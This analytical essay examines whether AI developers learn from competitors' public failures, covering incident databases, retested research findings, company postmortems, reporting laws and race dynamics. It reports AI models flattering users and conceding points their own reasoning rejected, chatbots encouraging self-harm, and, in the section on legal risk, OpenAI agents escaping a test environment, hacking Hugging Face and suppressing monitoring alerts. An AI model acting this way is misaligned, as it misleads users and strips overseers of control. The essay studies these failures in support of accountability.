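A critic could object that a shared technical cause does not excuse a developer once that cause is public. A company that releases a language model knowing that such models invent facts has accepted that its product will sometimes mislead people.

This is largely right as a claim about responsibility, because a developer without a technical fix can still limit its product, warn users or hold the product back. Apple suspended its news summaries and Character.AI ended open-ended chat for under-18s, though neither had solved the underlying problem.

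A company can avoid any failure by releasing nothing, so if withholding a product counted as a practical remedy, every repeated failure would be a failure to learn. Distinguishing failures to learn from shared technical causes would then no longer help in deciding what to fix. When a remedy exists, rivals need a reason to adopt it, but when none exists, somebody has to invent one, and more publicity about the failure won't do that.

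Whether a company should release a product with a flaw it can't fix depends on the harm the flaw could cause. A wrong profit margin in a summary is a nuisance for a reader who can check the original report, but a dangerous answer to a suicidal teenager may cause harm that can't be undone.

A common cause also makes a rival's failure a better warning. The more data and training two companies share, the more likely it is that a flaw in one company's model is also in the other's, and the less reason the second company has to assume its model is unaffected. At a minimum, the second company should test its own model. It can borrow the method, as xAI borrowed Anthropic's, but it also needs to decide in advance what result would delay the release. xAI released Grok 4.1 even though its test had shown a rise in sycophancy.

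## Failures that rivals avoided, and bias in the record

We know that Bard, Grok 4.1 and Meta's chatbots repeated earlier failures because somebody wrote about what went wrong. When a developer learns from a competitor and ships a product without the flaw, there is usually nothing to report. Because of this selection bias, a list of repeated failures is not enough to judge how well developers learn. We also need to know how often they launched a similar product and avoided the failure.

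### How a failure gets into the record

In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) describe six filters between an event and a public database. Someone has to be able to detect the harm, recognize it as an AI failure and record it. The record has to reach a person who reports it, the database has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the database's definition of an incident. A shocking answer from an American chatbot is very likely to get through if it goes viral and draws a company statement. A credit-scoring model that penalizes people in certain postcodes, in a country where few people speak English, probably won't. An avoided failure can't pass even the first filter, because there is no harm to detect.

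Repeats of famous failures are easier to find because heavy press coverage gives journalists a ready comparison for the next failure. Coverage varies widely, from 1 to 58 press reports per incident in the AI Incident Database, according to *From Incidents to Insights*. Journalists can also make these comparisons loosely. Suppose a new chatbot has a 10% chance of each of four unrelated embarrassments, only one of which is what happened to Tay, but the press would call any of them "another Tay". The chance of such a headline is 34% (1 − 0.9⁴), while the chance of repeating Tay's failure is only 10%.

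The record also misses real repeats. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compared 1,901 AI incidents with companies' disclosures to investors, warns that incident databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. A small developer elsewhere could repeat a famous failure without any database recording it. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce a single event to report. Databases therefore probably overstate how often developers repeat shocking outputs relative to slow harms.

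The bias can also change over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that public interest in AI increases the number of reported incidents, but that each incident may attract less coverage as AI becomes routine. The paper suggests that underreporting is now probably the much larger effect. A failure like Sydney's might get far fewer headlines now than Sydney's did.

### How much one repeat proves

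Even with a perfect record, a single repeat would be weak evidence that rivals had learned nothing. Suppose four rivals launch a similar product after a competitor's failure, and each has a 30% chance of the same failure if it has learned nothing. The chance of at least one repeat is then 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. If learning halves each rival's risk to 15%, the chance of at least one repeat is still 48%.

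Someone who began by thinking the two possibilities equally likely, and then heard that there had been at least one repeat, should now put the chance that the rivals learned nothing at about 61%. The exact number of repeats is more informative:

| Repeats among four launches | Chance if rivals learned nothing | Chance if learning halved the risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 52% |
| One | 41% | 37% |
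| Two | 26% | 10% |
| Three or four | 8% | 1% |

Exactly one repeat is almost as likely if the rivals had learned from the failure as if they had not. Two or more repeats would be better evidence that they had not learned, provided the launches are independent. Launches often aren't independent, because a common cause could produce several repeats at once.

With more launches, at least one repeat of the failure becomes almost certain. After 20 launches, the chance is 99.9% without learning and 96% with it. Developers release new models often. Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models*, reports data from the web-hosting company Vercel in which AI models had a half-life of six weeks and most AI traffic ran on models less than two months old. These figures measure how fast customers switch, but customers could not switch that fast if developers rarely released models.

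A better test would compare the rate of failure before and after the first case became public. A researcher would need about 120 launches from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 30% to 15% at the usual level of statistical significance. No famous AI failure has that many comparable launches before and after it.

The number of people using a product also matters. Mengesha and colleagues show this with conversations in which Americans told a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Between 2024 and 2025, matching entries rose from 2 to 12 in the AI Incident Database and from 8 to 77 in a database run by the OECD. But most of the OECD entries were duplicates or general articles, and excluding them leaves one individual case in 2024 and three in 2025.

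Mengesha and colleagues then used the number of chatbot users and OpenAI's figures on suicidal users and unsafe replies to estimate how often these conversations went wrong. They estimated that there were about 4 million conversations with suicidal users in 2024 and 12 million in 2025, and that the chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in about 2.4 million of them in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The number of bad conversations therefore rose, but their share fell from about 60% to 33%.

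These estimates are rough. The researchers' model gave a 59% probability that use had risen while risk per conversation fell, and a 10% probability that both had risen. In the remaining cases, it could not classify the trend. The totals are probably too high, since OpenAI measured unsafe replies on especially challenging conversations. The estimate does show how reports can rise while the risk per conversation falls. But the researchers assumed that every other company's chatbot had improved as much as ChatGPT, so the estimate can't show that OpenAI's competitors learned anything.

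### Three failures that rivals may have avoided

A failure can disappear because developers fixed it or because they withdrew the product. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023) describes how Twitter removed its automatic photo cropping after people raised concerns about racial bias. That ended the harm, but it gave competitors no method for cropping photos fairly. Character.AI's decision to end open-ended chat for under-18s was also a withdrawal. The absence of a failure should count as a lesson learned only if rivals still offer something that could fail in the same way.

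Microsoft's Tay learned directly from strangers, and Meta planned BlenderBot 3 with that failure in mind. Meta still intended to learn from the public, but only by retraining on filtered conversations and keeping the model fixed between retrainings. This is among the clearest cases in the public record of a developer learning from a competitor.

The evidence is weaker for other developers. Luda, Sydney and Grok did not learn from strangers the way Tay did either, but developers have other reasons to use a fixed model. They can test it before release and know what every customer is getting, so many might have avoided live learning even if Tay had never existed.

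The public also helped shape a model again in OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update, which relied partly on users' thumbs-up clicks. This learning was slower, and no group of trolls could corrupt the model overnight, because OpenAI's engineers controlled when it was trained.

No rival's chatbot seems to have become as notorious as Microsoft's Sydney for insulting people or declaring its love in long chats. Rivals still offer long conversations, so they did not avoid the problem by adopting Microsoft's five-turn limit. Their models may be more stable, or such outbursts may no longer be newsworthy.

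Sycophancy remains a problem. *Measuring LLM Sycophancy under Sustained Multi-Turn Pressure* (Huang, 2026) tested four commercial systems and three versions of a small open model on 100 questions with a false assumption and 100 unethical requests. A model played a stubborn, mistaken user who adapted its arguments over as many as 25 turns. Every model tested gave in more often as the conversation grew longer, and emotional appeals were the tactic most associated with getting them to give in. Where the researchers could read a model's reasoning, it often still contained the correct position while the reply conceded the point, so ignorance does not explain the failure.

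Huang measured giving in, which is different from the hostility Sydney was famous for, and the two may have different remedies. Still, a developer could easily conclude from the lack of new cases like Sydney that long conversations are now safe, and this result suggests they are not.

**Invented citations** are the best candidate for a failure that has nearly disappeared while developers kept offering the product. In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews, and found that 55% of the works it cited did not exist. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, sent the same prompts to recent models. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented a citation, though some other models still do. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, a blog post about the study, describes the leading models'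 rate of invented citations as at or approaching zero.

Models from competing companies improved on the same task, but this doesn't show why they improved. Developers may have trained their models not to invent citations after seeing the problem embarrass a competitor, or after finding it in their own models. More capable models may also remember more real papers.

### Fifty published findings, retested

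The citation test was one of 50 that Queen and Zou, both at Stanford University, published on 2 November 2026. They chose widely cited findings about language models and reran the original tests on 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. The models varied in size, and some were open and others closed.

For each finding, Queen and Zou fitted a trend line through the results by model release date. They then compared the fitted effect on 30 September 2026 with the effect in the original paper. A relative effect of 1 meant the effect was as strong as in the original paper, and 0 meant it had disappeared. They called a finding expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remained.

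| Verdict | Findings | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | 44% | Miscounting letters, inventing citations, missing facts in the middle of long texts |
| Weakened | 17 | 34% | Social biases, inventing names of software packages, falling for jailbreaks and prompt injection |
| Persisted | 8 | 16% | Mostly preferences and judgement |
| Strengthened | 3 | 6% | Models favouring their own answers when they act as judges |

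The expired findings mostly concerned things that earlier models could not do and newer ones can. In *AI Models No Longer Invent References but Flatter More and More*, an article in the Russian magazine TechInsider, Gubailovsky (2026) reports that these effects lasted about 16 months on average after publication. Models stopped overthinking simple arithmetic within about six weeks, but a tendency to describe Black women as "resilient" lasted more than three years.

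Six of the 11 findings about sycophancy and deception expired, including the finding that models abandon a correct answer when a user challenges it. But models' tendency to match their praise to the user's preference grew stronger, even though OpenAI's withdrawal of the flattering GPT-4o had made excessive praise one of the industry's best-known failures.

The expired result on abandoning correct answers seems to conflict with Huang's finding that models give way under pressure. Conversation length probably explains much of the difference, because a model can learn to resist one objection and still give in after repeated objections. Most earlier tests used short, scripted conversations, and Huang found that such tests underestimate sycophancy.

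### What the retest says about learning from rivals

Of these findings, 78% have expired or weakened, which is evidence against the view that developers never learn from known problems. It is much weaker evidence that they learn from one another's public failures.

Most of these research findings never became scandals. A published test is also easier to act on than a scandal, because it includes questions that any developer can ask its own model. Many scandals, including Grok's in July 2025, involve more than the model, so sending old prompts to new models would not reveal them.

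An effect can also fade without any company learning from another. *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (Axios, 2026) quotes Mark Finlayson, a computer scientist at Florida International University, as saying that AI companies spend their time "producing models that respond to observed problems". The companies may have observed those problems in their own products. A company may also have trained its model on a famous question, such as how many times the letter "r" appears in "strawberry", without fixing the general weakness.

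Selection bias also affects the retest. A finding is more likely to become widely cited if its effect is large, and unusually large effects tend to shrink on a second measurement even if nothing has changed. Queen and Zou checked whether they could reproduce the original results, which should reduce this problem. Their verdicts describe the overall trend, so a failure they call "expired" can remain strong in one developer's models.

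Researchers who want to know whether publicity about one company changes its rivals have to compare companies that were named with companies that were not. Facial-analysis software provides a rare example. In February 2018, the Gender Shades audit reported that software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii often misjudged the gender of darker-skinned women. All three released new versions within seven months of hearing about the results, and their error rates for this group fell by 18 to 30 percentage points.

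Amazon and Kairos, a smaller company, sold similar software but were not among the companies named in the audit. In August 2018, Amazon's software still misidentified the gender of 31% of darker-skinned women, and Kairos's misidentified 22.5%, although Kairos had publicly discussed the audit. Nobody had measured either product a year earlier, so both may have improved somewhat, but they clearly had not closed the gap that the audit had publicized.

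Auditors later tested Amazon publicly too, and the company released an update. *Saving Face* (2020) found that Amazon and Microsoft then had their smallest gaps between groups in gender classification, the task auditors had tested them both on. Large gaps remained on other tasks, and the study suggests that public audits may push companies to fix only what the auditors measured.

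## What public postmortems tell a competitor

The company that failed writes the postmortem and decides how much to explain. Most postmortems describe roughly what went wrong, but few include enough detail for a competitor's engineer to find out whether the same thing is about to happen at their own company. Gender Shades, by contrast, tested facial-analysis software from outside, and the companies it named knew what to measure again.

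### What a rival's engineer needs

That engineer would want six things:

1. the change that triggered the failure, which shows where to look
2. the mechanism, or how that change produced the bad behaviour
3. the reason the developer's tests missed it
4. who decided to launch, and on what evidence
5. the remedy, including any side effects
6. a test that other companies can run on their own products

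The test is probably the most useful part of a postmortem, because an engineer can use it without believing the explanation. A competitor couldn't tell whether xAI or Musk was right about why Grok produced hateful posts, but it could give its own bot a thread full of such posts and check whether the bot's replies were hateful too.

The launch decision matters more to managers. If a rival learns that favorable A/B test results outweighed the doubts of expert testers, it can change its own rules for releasing a model, even if its training methods are quite different.

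### OpenAI's two posts about GPT-4o

OpenAI published two posts within a week about the update that made GPT-4o more flattering to users. In the shorter one, OpenAI listed general plans, such as letting users choose between default personalities, but did not describe its pre-release tests or explain why it had launched the update. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, called that post "relatively thin" but found it notable that OpenAI had published anything about a bug in a chatbot's personality.

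The longer post followed on 2 May 2025. Willison was delighted with it and compared it to the good postmortems that software engineers write after an outage. He concluded that OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust automated tests and A/B results over its testers' unease. He was also surprised that the company seemed never to have trained on thumbs-up clicks in this way before, though it had collected them for years.

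A competitor could have used other details too. OpenAI had seen ChatGPT's memory of past conversations make flattery worse in some cases, which is useful to anyone about to add memory to a chatbot. The company also admitted it had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

Even the longer post left out details a competitor could use. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy but did not publish the test. It said that its first fix was to edit the system prompt, but not which words it changed. Willison suspected that OpenAI had removed the line "Try to match the user's vibe", though the company had not confirmed this. Ten weeks later, xAI blamed Grok's behaviour on three lines, one of which was an instruction to reflect the tone of other people's posts. If Willison was right, publishing the edit could have given OpenAI's competitors a specific reason to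 search their own prompts, including retired ones, for similar instructions.

### Seven accounts compared

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), one of the most useful postmortems for a rival, explains a trivial failure in which the company's models began putting goblins and gremlins into their metaphors. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The company traced most of the mentions to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 66.7% of them but only 2.5% of responses. The word was therefore almost 80 times as common per response with that personality as without it.

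To find the cause, OpenAI compared pairs of outputs its models produced for the same task during reinforcement learning, one with a creature word and one without. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward signal for the Nerdy personality tended to score the version with the creature word higher. Training then spread these words to ordinary conversations, partly because engineers reused the model's outputs as examples for later training.

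Any developer can copy this method. An engineer worried about flattery could compare how a reward signal scores two answers to the same question, one with a compliment and one without.

The table compares this account with six others.

| Account | Trigger | Mechanism | Why tests missed it | Launch decision | Remedy | Test others can run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft on Tay, 2016 | Coordinated attack | An unnamed "vulnerability" | Did not foresee this attack | Reassuring user studies; no names | Shutdown; no details of a fix | None |
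| Raghavan on Gemini images, 2024 | Tuning to show a range of people | No exceptions, and growing caution | No explanation | No explanation | Pause; more testing | A few example prompts |
| OpenAI on GPT-4o, shorter post, 2025 | Changes to personality | Too much focus on short-term feedback | No explanation | No explanation | Rollback; general plans | None |
| OpenAI on GPT-4o, longer post, 2025 | Several changes, including a thumbs-up signal | Weaker main reward signal | No test for sycophancy | A/B test outweighed testers' doubts; no names | Rollback; behaviour can block a launch | None |
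| xAI's statement on Grok, July 2025 | Update that restored old instructions | Three lines of the prompt | No explanation | No explanation | Deleted instructions, rewrote code | The three lines, for use in a rival's own prompt |
| Anthropic on Claude Code, 2026 | Three dated changes | A cause for each change | Narrow tests; a bug that needed an idle session | Good internal test results; no names | Reversals and a bug fix; wider tests of prompt edits | The faulty instruction, but not the test that exposed it |
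| OpenAI on goblins, 2026 | Reward for a playful style | Habit spread through later training | No test score pointed to it | No explanation | Removed the reward, filtered the data | Comparing scores with and without a word |

Microsoft told competitors that filters, user studies and stress tests had not been enough to protect Tay. But it never described the vulnerability, the part another developer could most easily have checked for.

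xAI was much more specific about the cause. It gave the hour of the faulty update and quoted the lines responsible, so a rival could put the same lines into its own prompt and see what happened. The missing part is how the update got through. In the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), US lawmakers asked xAI whether its checks before the updates of 14 May and 4 July had given any sign that Grok might turn antisemitic and, if so, why the company had released them. They also asked what checks xAI had added after promising stricter review in May. Engineers at other companies would want the same answers.

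Anthropic gave the clearest explanation of how a fault can get past careful checks. The bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning went undetected through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by the company's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce, and one of them hid it in most sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

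Anthropic then gave the faulty code to its own models to review. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could see all the related code, while the older Opus 4.6 missed it. A competitor could run the same test on its own past bugs before relying on a model to review new code.

Anthropic's account is less helpful about its instruction to keep answers short. The company published the exact limits, 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in most final answers, but did not identify the evaluation that showed the 3% drop in quality. A competitor that tried the same limits might easily rely on evaluations that don't show the drop, as Anthropic did for weeks.

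None of the seven accounts identifies the person or committee that approved the launch. Even without a name, a competitor would benefit from knowing whether the safety team could have stopped the release and whether anyone asked it to.

### Why companies hold back

Legal risk is a strong reason to publish less. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over a July incident in which its AI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta drew on OpenAI's own publications, including an October disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. A lawyer at another developer could reasonably conclude that a candid report may later become evidence.

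But the same lawsuit shows that withholding failures is risky too. Bonta alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but disclosed only 27 publicly, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). He cites that gap in arguing that the company misled the public. OpenAI replied that every major AI lab had identified the same challenge and that it had been transparent since the hack, including by publishing detailed technical and independent reports.

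Companies also have trade secrets to protect. The exact weights of OpenAI's reward signals would help a rival understand the GPT-4o failure, but they would also help it train a competing model. When Anthropic published a postmortem in September 2025 on three infrastructure bugs that had worsened Claude's answers, it wrote that it does not usually share so much technical detail. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, quoted that remark and welcomed the exception.

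But trade secrets can't explain most of the gaps in the table. Google, xAI and OpenAI (in its shorter post) all left out why tests missed the problem and how the company decided to launch. Explaining either wouldn't have to reveal much about how to train a model, but it could show that the company had been careless, which is what a plaintiff or reporter would look for. Publishing the test questions would also give away little, though the company might worry that rivals would train on them.

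How much a failure damages a company's reputation depends on what went wrong. The two most detailed accounts in the table concern goblins and a forgetful coding tool, which annoyed people but did not insult an ethnic group or harm a child. Companies can be frank about failures like these much more easily. Seven accounts are too few to show that companies generally explain serious failures in less detail, but if they do, competitors will learn less from those failures than from minor ones.

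Sometimes a company does not yet know the cause of a failure. OpenAI called its first explanation of the GPT-4o failure an "early assessment". It noticed a rise in its models' mentions of goblins in November, but found the link to the Nerdy personality only several months later, after it had launched GPT-5.4. By the time it found the root cause, it had begun training GPT-5.5, which had the same habit. A wrong explanation published quickly could lead other developers to look for the wrong cause. A company can reduce that risk by publishing what it knows, marking its guesses and adding a fuller account later, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

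Detail can also win back some trust. *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem* reports that Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee who had been criticizing the company, was glad it had written up the GPT-4o failure. He noted that the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which only the longer post had disclosed. He warned that including thumbs-up data at all is risky, and any competitor could read that warning. But this is only the reaction of a few experts, and nobody has shown that a frank postmortem keeps customers. The company that publishes one also bears the legal risk alone, while its rivals share the benefit.

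### What databases and reporting laws add

Incident databases make the published accounts easier to find. The AI Incident Database lists Tay as incident 6, with 28 reports that include the full text of Microsoft's apology. An engineer can read the apology alongside the press coverage, even if the original page disappears. But the database can't supply details of the vulnerability that Microsoft left out.

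A reporting law could supply such details, since it can compel a company to disclose what it would rather keep private. California's SB 53, now in force, requires developers of frontier models, the most powerful ones, to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, according to the National Law Review.

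*California SB 53* (2025) sets a very high threshold for the incidents it covers. According to the National Law Review, it covers loss of control that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, some deception by a model, and unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A California Assembly committee's analysis of the bill describes a catastrophic risk as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Whether theft of the weights or tampering with them counts also depends on what results.

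Tay's racism, Gemini's historical images, Bard's mistake about a telescope and GPT-4o's flattery would fall far below this threshold. A teenager's suicide after long conversations with a chatbot is harder to classify because it involves a death. But it would count under the law only if a loss of control caused the death, and a developer could argue that a chatbot answering its user was working much as intended.

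The state said that even the Hugging Face hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. By Bonta's account, about 700 agents attacked the platform over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face found that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets, harm far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI disclosed the hack anyway, and a month later it asked California to strengthen the law, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. In *Trust but Verify*, a study of how California should carry out SB 53, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) also want the state to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

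Competitors will see little of what developers do report. California's Office of Emergency Services must begin publishing annual, anonymized reports of critical safety incidents by 1 January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models*. As of December 2026, the law has not yet required the state to publish a report that competitors could read.

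Those reports should still be of some use without company names, because an engineer needs the mechanism and the test more than the name. A bigger problem is that the office must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack, and that could easily include the mechanism. Large developers also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The law does not require the state to share those summaries with other developers.

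SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a transparency report, with the results of its safety assessments, before it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Rivals can learn from the report which failures the developer tested for. But the law probably would not have required a report for the July 2025 Grok update, because that update changed only the code and instructions around the model.

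New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier-model laws that cover incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Its threshold is lower than California's, since a single death can qualify, as can a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights. Unlawful discrimination or a suicide linked to a chatbot might count, but an embarrassing advertisement or a fawning chatbot would not. The Act does not require anyone to publish these reports or share them with competitors.

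## Shipping a known failure: competition and product choices

Even a complete postmortem can't help if a competitor already knows about the failure and releases its product anyway. OpenAI launched its flattering GPT-4o despite testers' doubts, and xAI launched Grok 4.1 after its own test showed a rise in sycophancy. A developer may do this because waiting would put it too far behind its rivals, or because it doesn't consider the result much of a failure.

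### A rule for when developers release

Suppose a developer releases a product when the gain from releasing now exceeds the chance of failure multiplied by the loss it expects to bear if the product fails. The gain is what the developer would give up by waiting, such as sales, users and attention. The loss includes fines, departing customers and embarrassment, but not harm to other people that never affects the developer.

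The figures in this table are made up. In each case, the developer could prevent the failure by delaying the product for two months.

| Situation | Gain from releasing now | Chance of failure | Loss if it fails | Expected loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No close rival | $5m | 10% | $100m | $10m | Wait |
| Close rival | $20m | 10% | $100m | $10m | Release |
| Close rival that has just failed publicly | $20m | 25% | $100m | $25m | Wait |
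| No close rival, and the developer minds the failure less | $5m | 10% | $30m | $3m | Release |

In this case, competition quadruples the developer's loss from waiting, so the developer releases a product it would otherwise have held back. A developer that is less concerned about the failure releases the product even without a close rival. A competitor's scandal should make developers more cautious, because it shows them that the failure is more likely than they thought.

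The delay also has to reduce the risk enough to justify its cost. If two months of work would lower the chance of failure only from 10% to 6%, waiting would save an expected $4 million but cost $5 million, even without a close rival. A developer with no good remedy therefore has a stronger reason to release.

### A model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety competing teams would give up in a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

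A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose one of n equally cautious teams lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth se more to it than losing to a rival, so it gains εse/µ. But if it wins, which happens with probability 1/n, the risk of disaster is higher by ε, so the cut costs it ε/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

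s = µ/(en)

If µ is at least en, the teams choose complete safety. With µ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster when µ = 1:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
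|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In the model, more enmity between teams always makes the race more dangerous, and adding teams usually does too. But adding teams can reduce the danger when capability matters much more than risk-taking (a high µ) and each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams then take the most risk, and they are less likely to win against more competitors.

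The race is more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities than when they know nothing about capabilities. When every team knows how the others are doing, the most capable team always wins, but the size of its lead limits how much safety it chooses. With e = 1, a team that is 0.2 ahead of the runner-up chooses a safety level of 0.2. Public benchmarks give AI developers roughly this kind of information about each other.

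The model is a poor guide to the size of the effect for chatbots. Armstrong and colleagues assume one race with one winner and a disaster that is equally bad for every team. Chatbot developers release products every few months, share a market, and can withdraw a product that fails. Those differences should reduce the pressure to cut corners. But much of the harm from a bad chatbot falls on its users rather than the company, which makes cutting corners more attractive than in the model. A team in the model also can't learn from a rival's accident, because the race ends when one team builds the first AI.

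### Evidence that developers hurry

Google posted its Bard advertisement less than ten weeks after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and Microsoft demonstrated its Bing chatbot the next day. In April 2023, *The New York Times* reported that Google had released its chatbot the month before even though two employees who reviewed AI products had tried to stop the launch, because they thought the chatbot made inaccurate and dangerous statements.

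The mistake in the advertisement fits this explanation less well, because checking one claim would not have delayed anything. In the rush, Google probably gave nobody the job of checking, rather than weighing the risk and accepting it.

OpenAI also seems to have hurried its safety reviews. In an article about the company's April 2025 safety framework, The Decoder mentioned reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened these reviews since GPT-4. Adam Raine's family alleges something similar about GPT-4o, though no court has tested the claim. Shorter reviews aren't necessarily worse, because automated tests can check more in less time. But the update that made GPT-4o more flattering did well in automated tests that didn't measure flattery.

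Developers have also put competition into their written safety policies. OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 that says it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It set itself four conditions:

- confirm rigorously that the risks have really changed
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly
- judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
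- keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's

Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the framework singled out this clause. The last condition limits the damage, because OpenAI could relax its safeguards towards a careless rival's level but not below it. However, OpenAI itself judges the overall risk. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework to meet new legal requirements and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

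Anthropic went further and dropped a safety commitment in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, released on 24 February 2026. The first version had committed the company to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", PC Gamer reported. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation, according to Semafor. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect from 8 July, includes an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors".

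According to the new policy, if one developer paused and others didn't, those "with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. This is a serious argument, but a pause by one company would remove one source of risk. Continuing is safer only if the careful company's research and influence reduce the danger by more than its models add. The company making that judgement also profits from continuing.

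These policies concern catastrophic risks, not flattery or rude posts, but they show that two leading developers explicitly consider their rivals' actions when deciding how cautious to be. A developer that openly does this for catastrophic risks is unlikely to ignore competition when the likely consequence is brief bad publicity.

### Scandals can cost money, and caution can sell

Competition should discourage carelessness, since customers can leave a company whose product embarrasses or hurts them, but it may also push companies to rush. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value on the day Reuters reported Bard's mistake. But investors may also have feared that Google was falling behind Microsoft. If so, the loss gave Google a reason to hurry as well as to check its facts.

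The financial effects of Grok's sexualized images, which spread in the winter of 2025–26, are also mixed. SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, set aside more than $500 million for possible litigation losses, partly because of complaints about those images (Zeff and Dave, *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*, 2026). That is about 3% of SpaceX's 2025 revenue of $18.67 billion. But it is about 60% of the $818 million that the company's AI unit, which includes X, earned in the first quarter of 2026 (Axios, *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought*, 2026). How large the loss seems therefore depends on whether the decision-maker is thinking about SpaceX as a whole or about Grok.

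Meanwhile, Grok gained users. Its average daily downloads were 72% higher from 1 to 19 January 2026 than in the same part of December, according to figures from the research firm Sensor Tower cited in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a *Washington Post* investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin. The scandal evidently didn't prevent this growth, though it may not have caused it, since Musk was also promoting a new model at the time.

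Customers are most willing to pay for a cautious product when its failures would hurt them too. A bank that puts a chatbot on its website has good reason to pay for one that won't insult people. Someone who wants a fake nude picture of a classmate wants a permissive product, and the harm falls on the classmate, who isn't the customer. Permissive products can also attract a lot of use. According to Herald Business, The Information cited two former xAI employees in reporting that more than half of Grok's traffic involved pornographic or other adult content.

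### When a rival doesn't see a failure

Musk presented Grok as a "maximally truth-seeking" alternative to competitors he considered "woke". Ashley St. Clair, a writer who is in a custody dispute with Musk over their child, told the *Post* that he often showed her messages asking xAI's engineers to make Grok "more 'based'". A former employee said Musk pushed for a less restricted model and saw safety measures as censorship, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. Both have grievances, but their accounts are consistent with Musk's public statements.

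A competitor's offensive chatbot is an ambiguous warning to a company with those aims. xAI didn't want Grok to praise Hitler, and apologized when it did in July 2025. But xAI did want Grok to offend politically correct people, and a product built to offend some people is more likely to offend in ways its developer didn't intend. Those aims explain why xAI accepted more risk, but not why it failed to check Grok's replies for Nazism.

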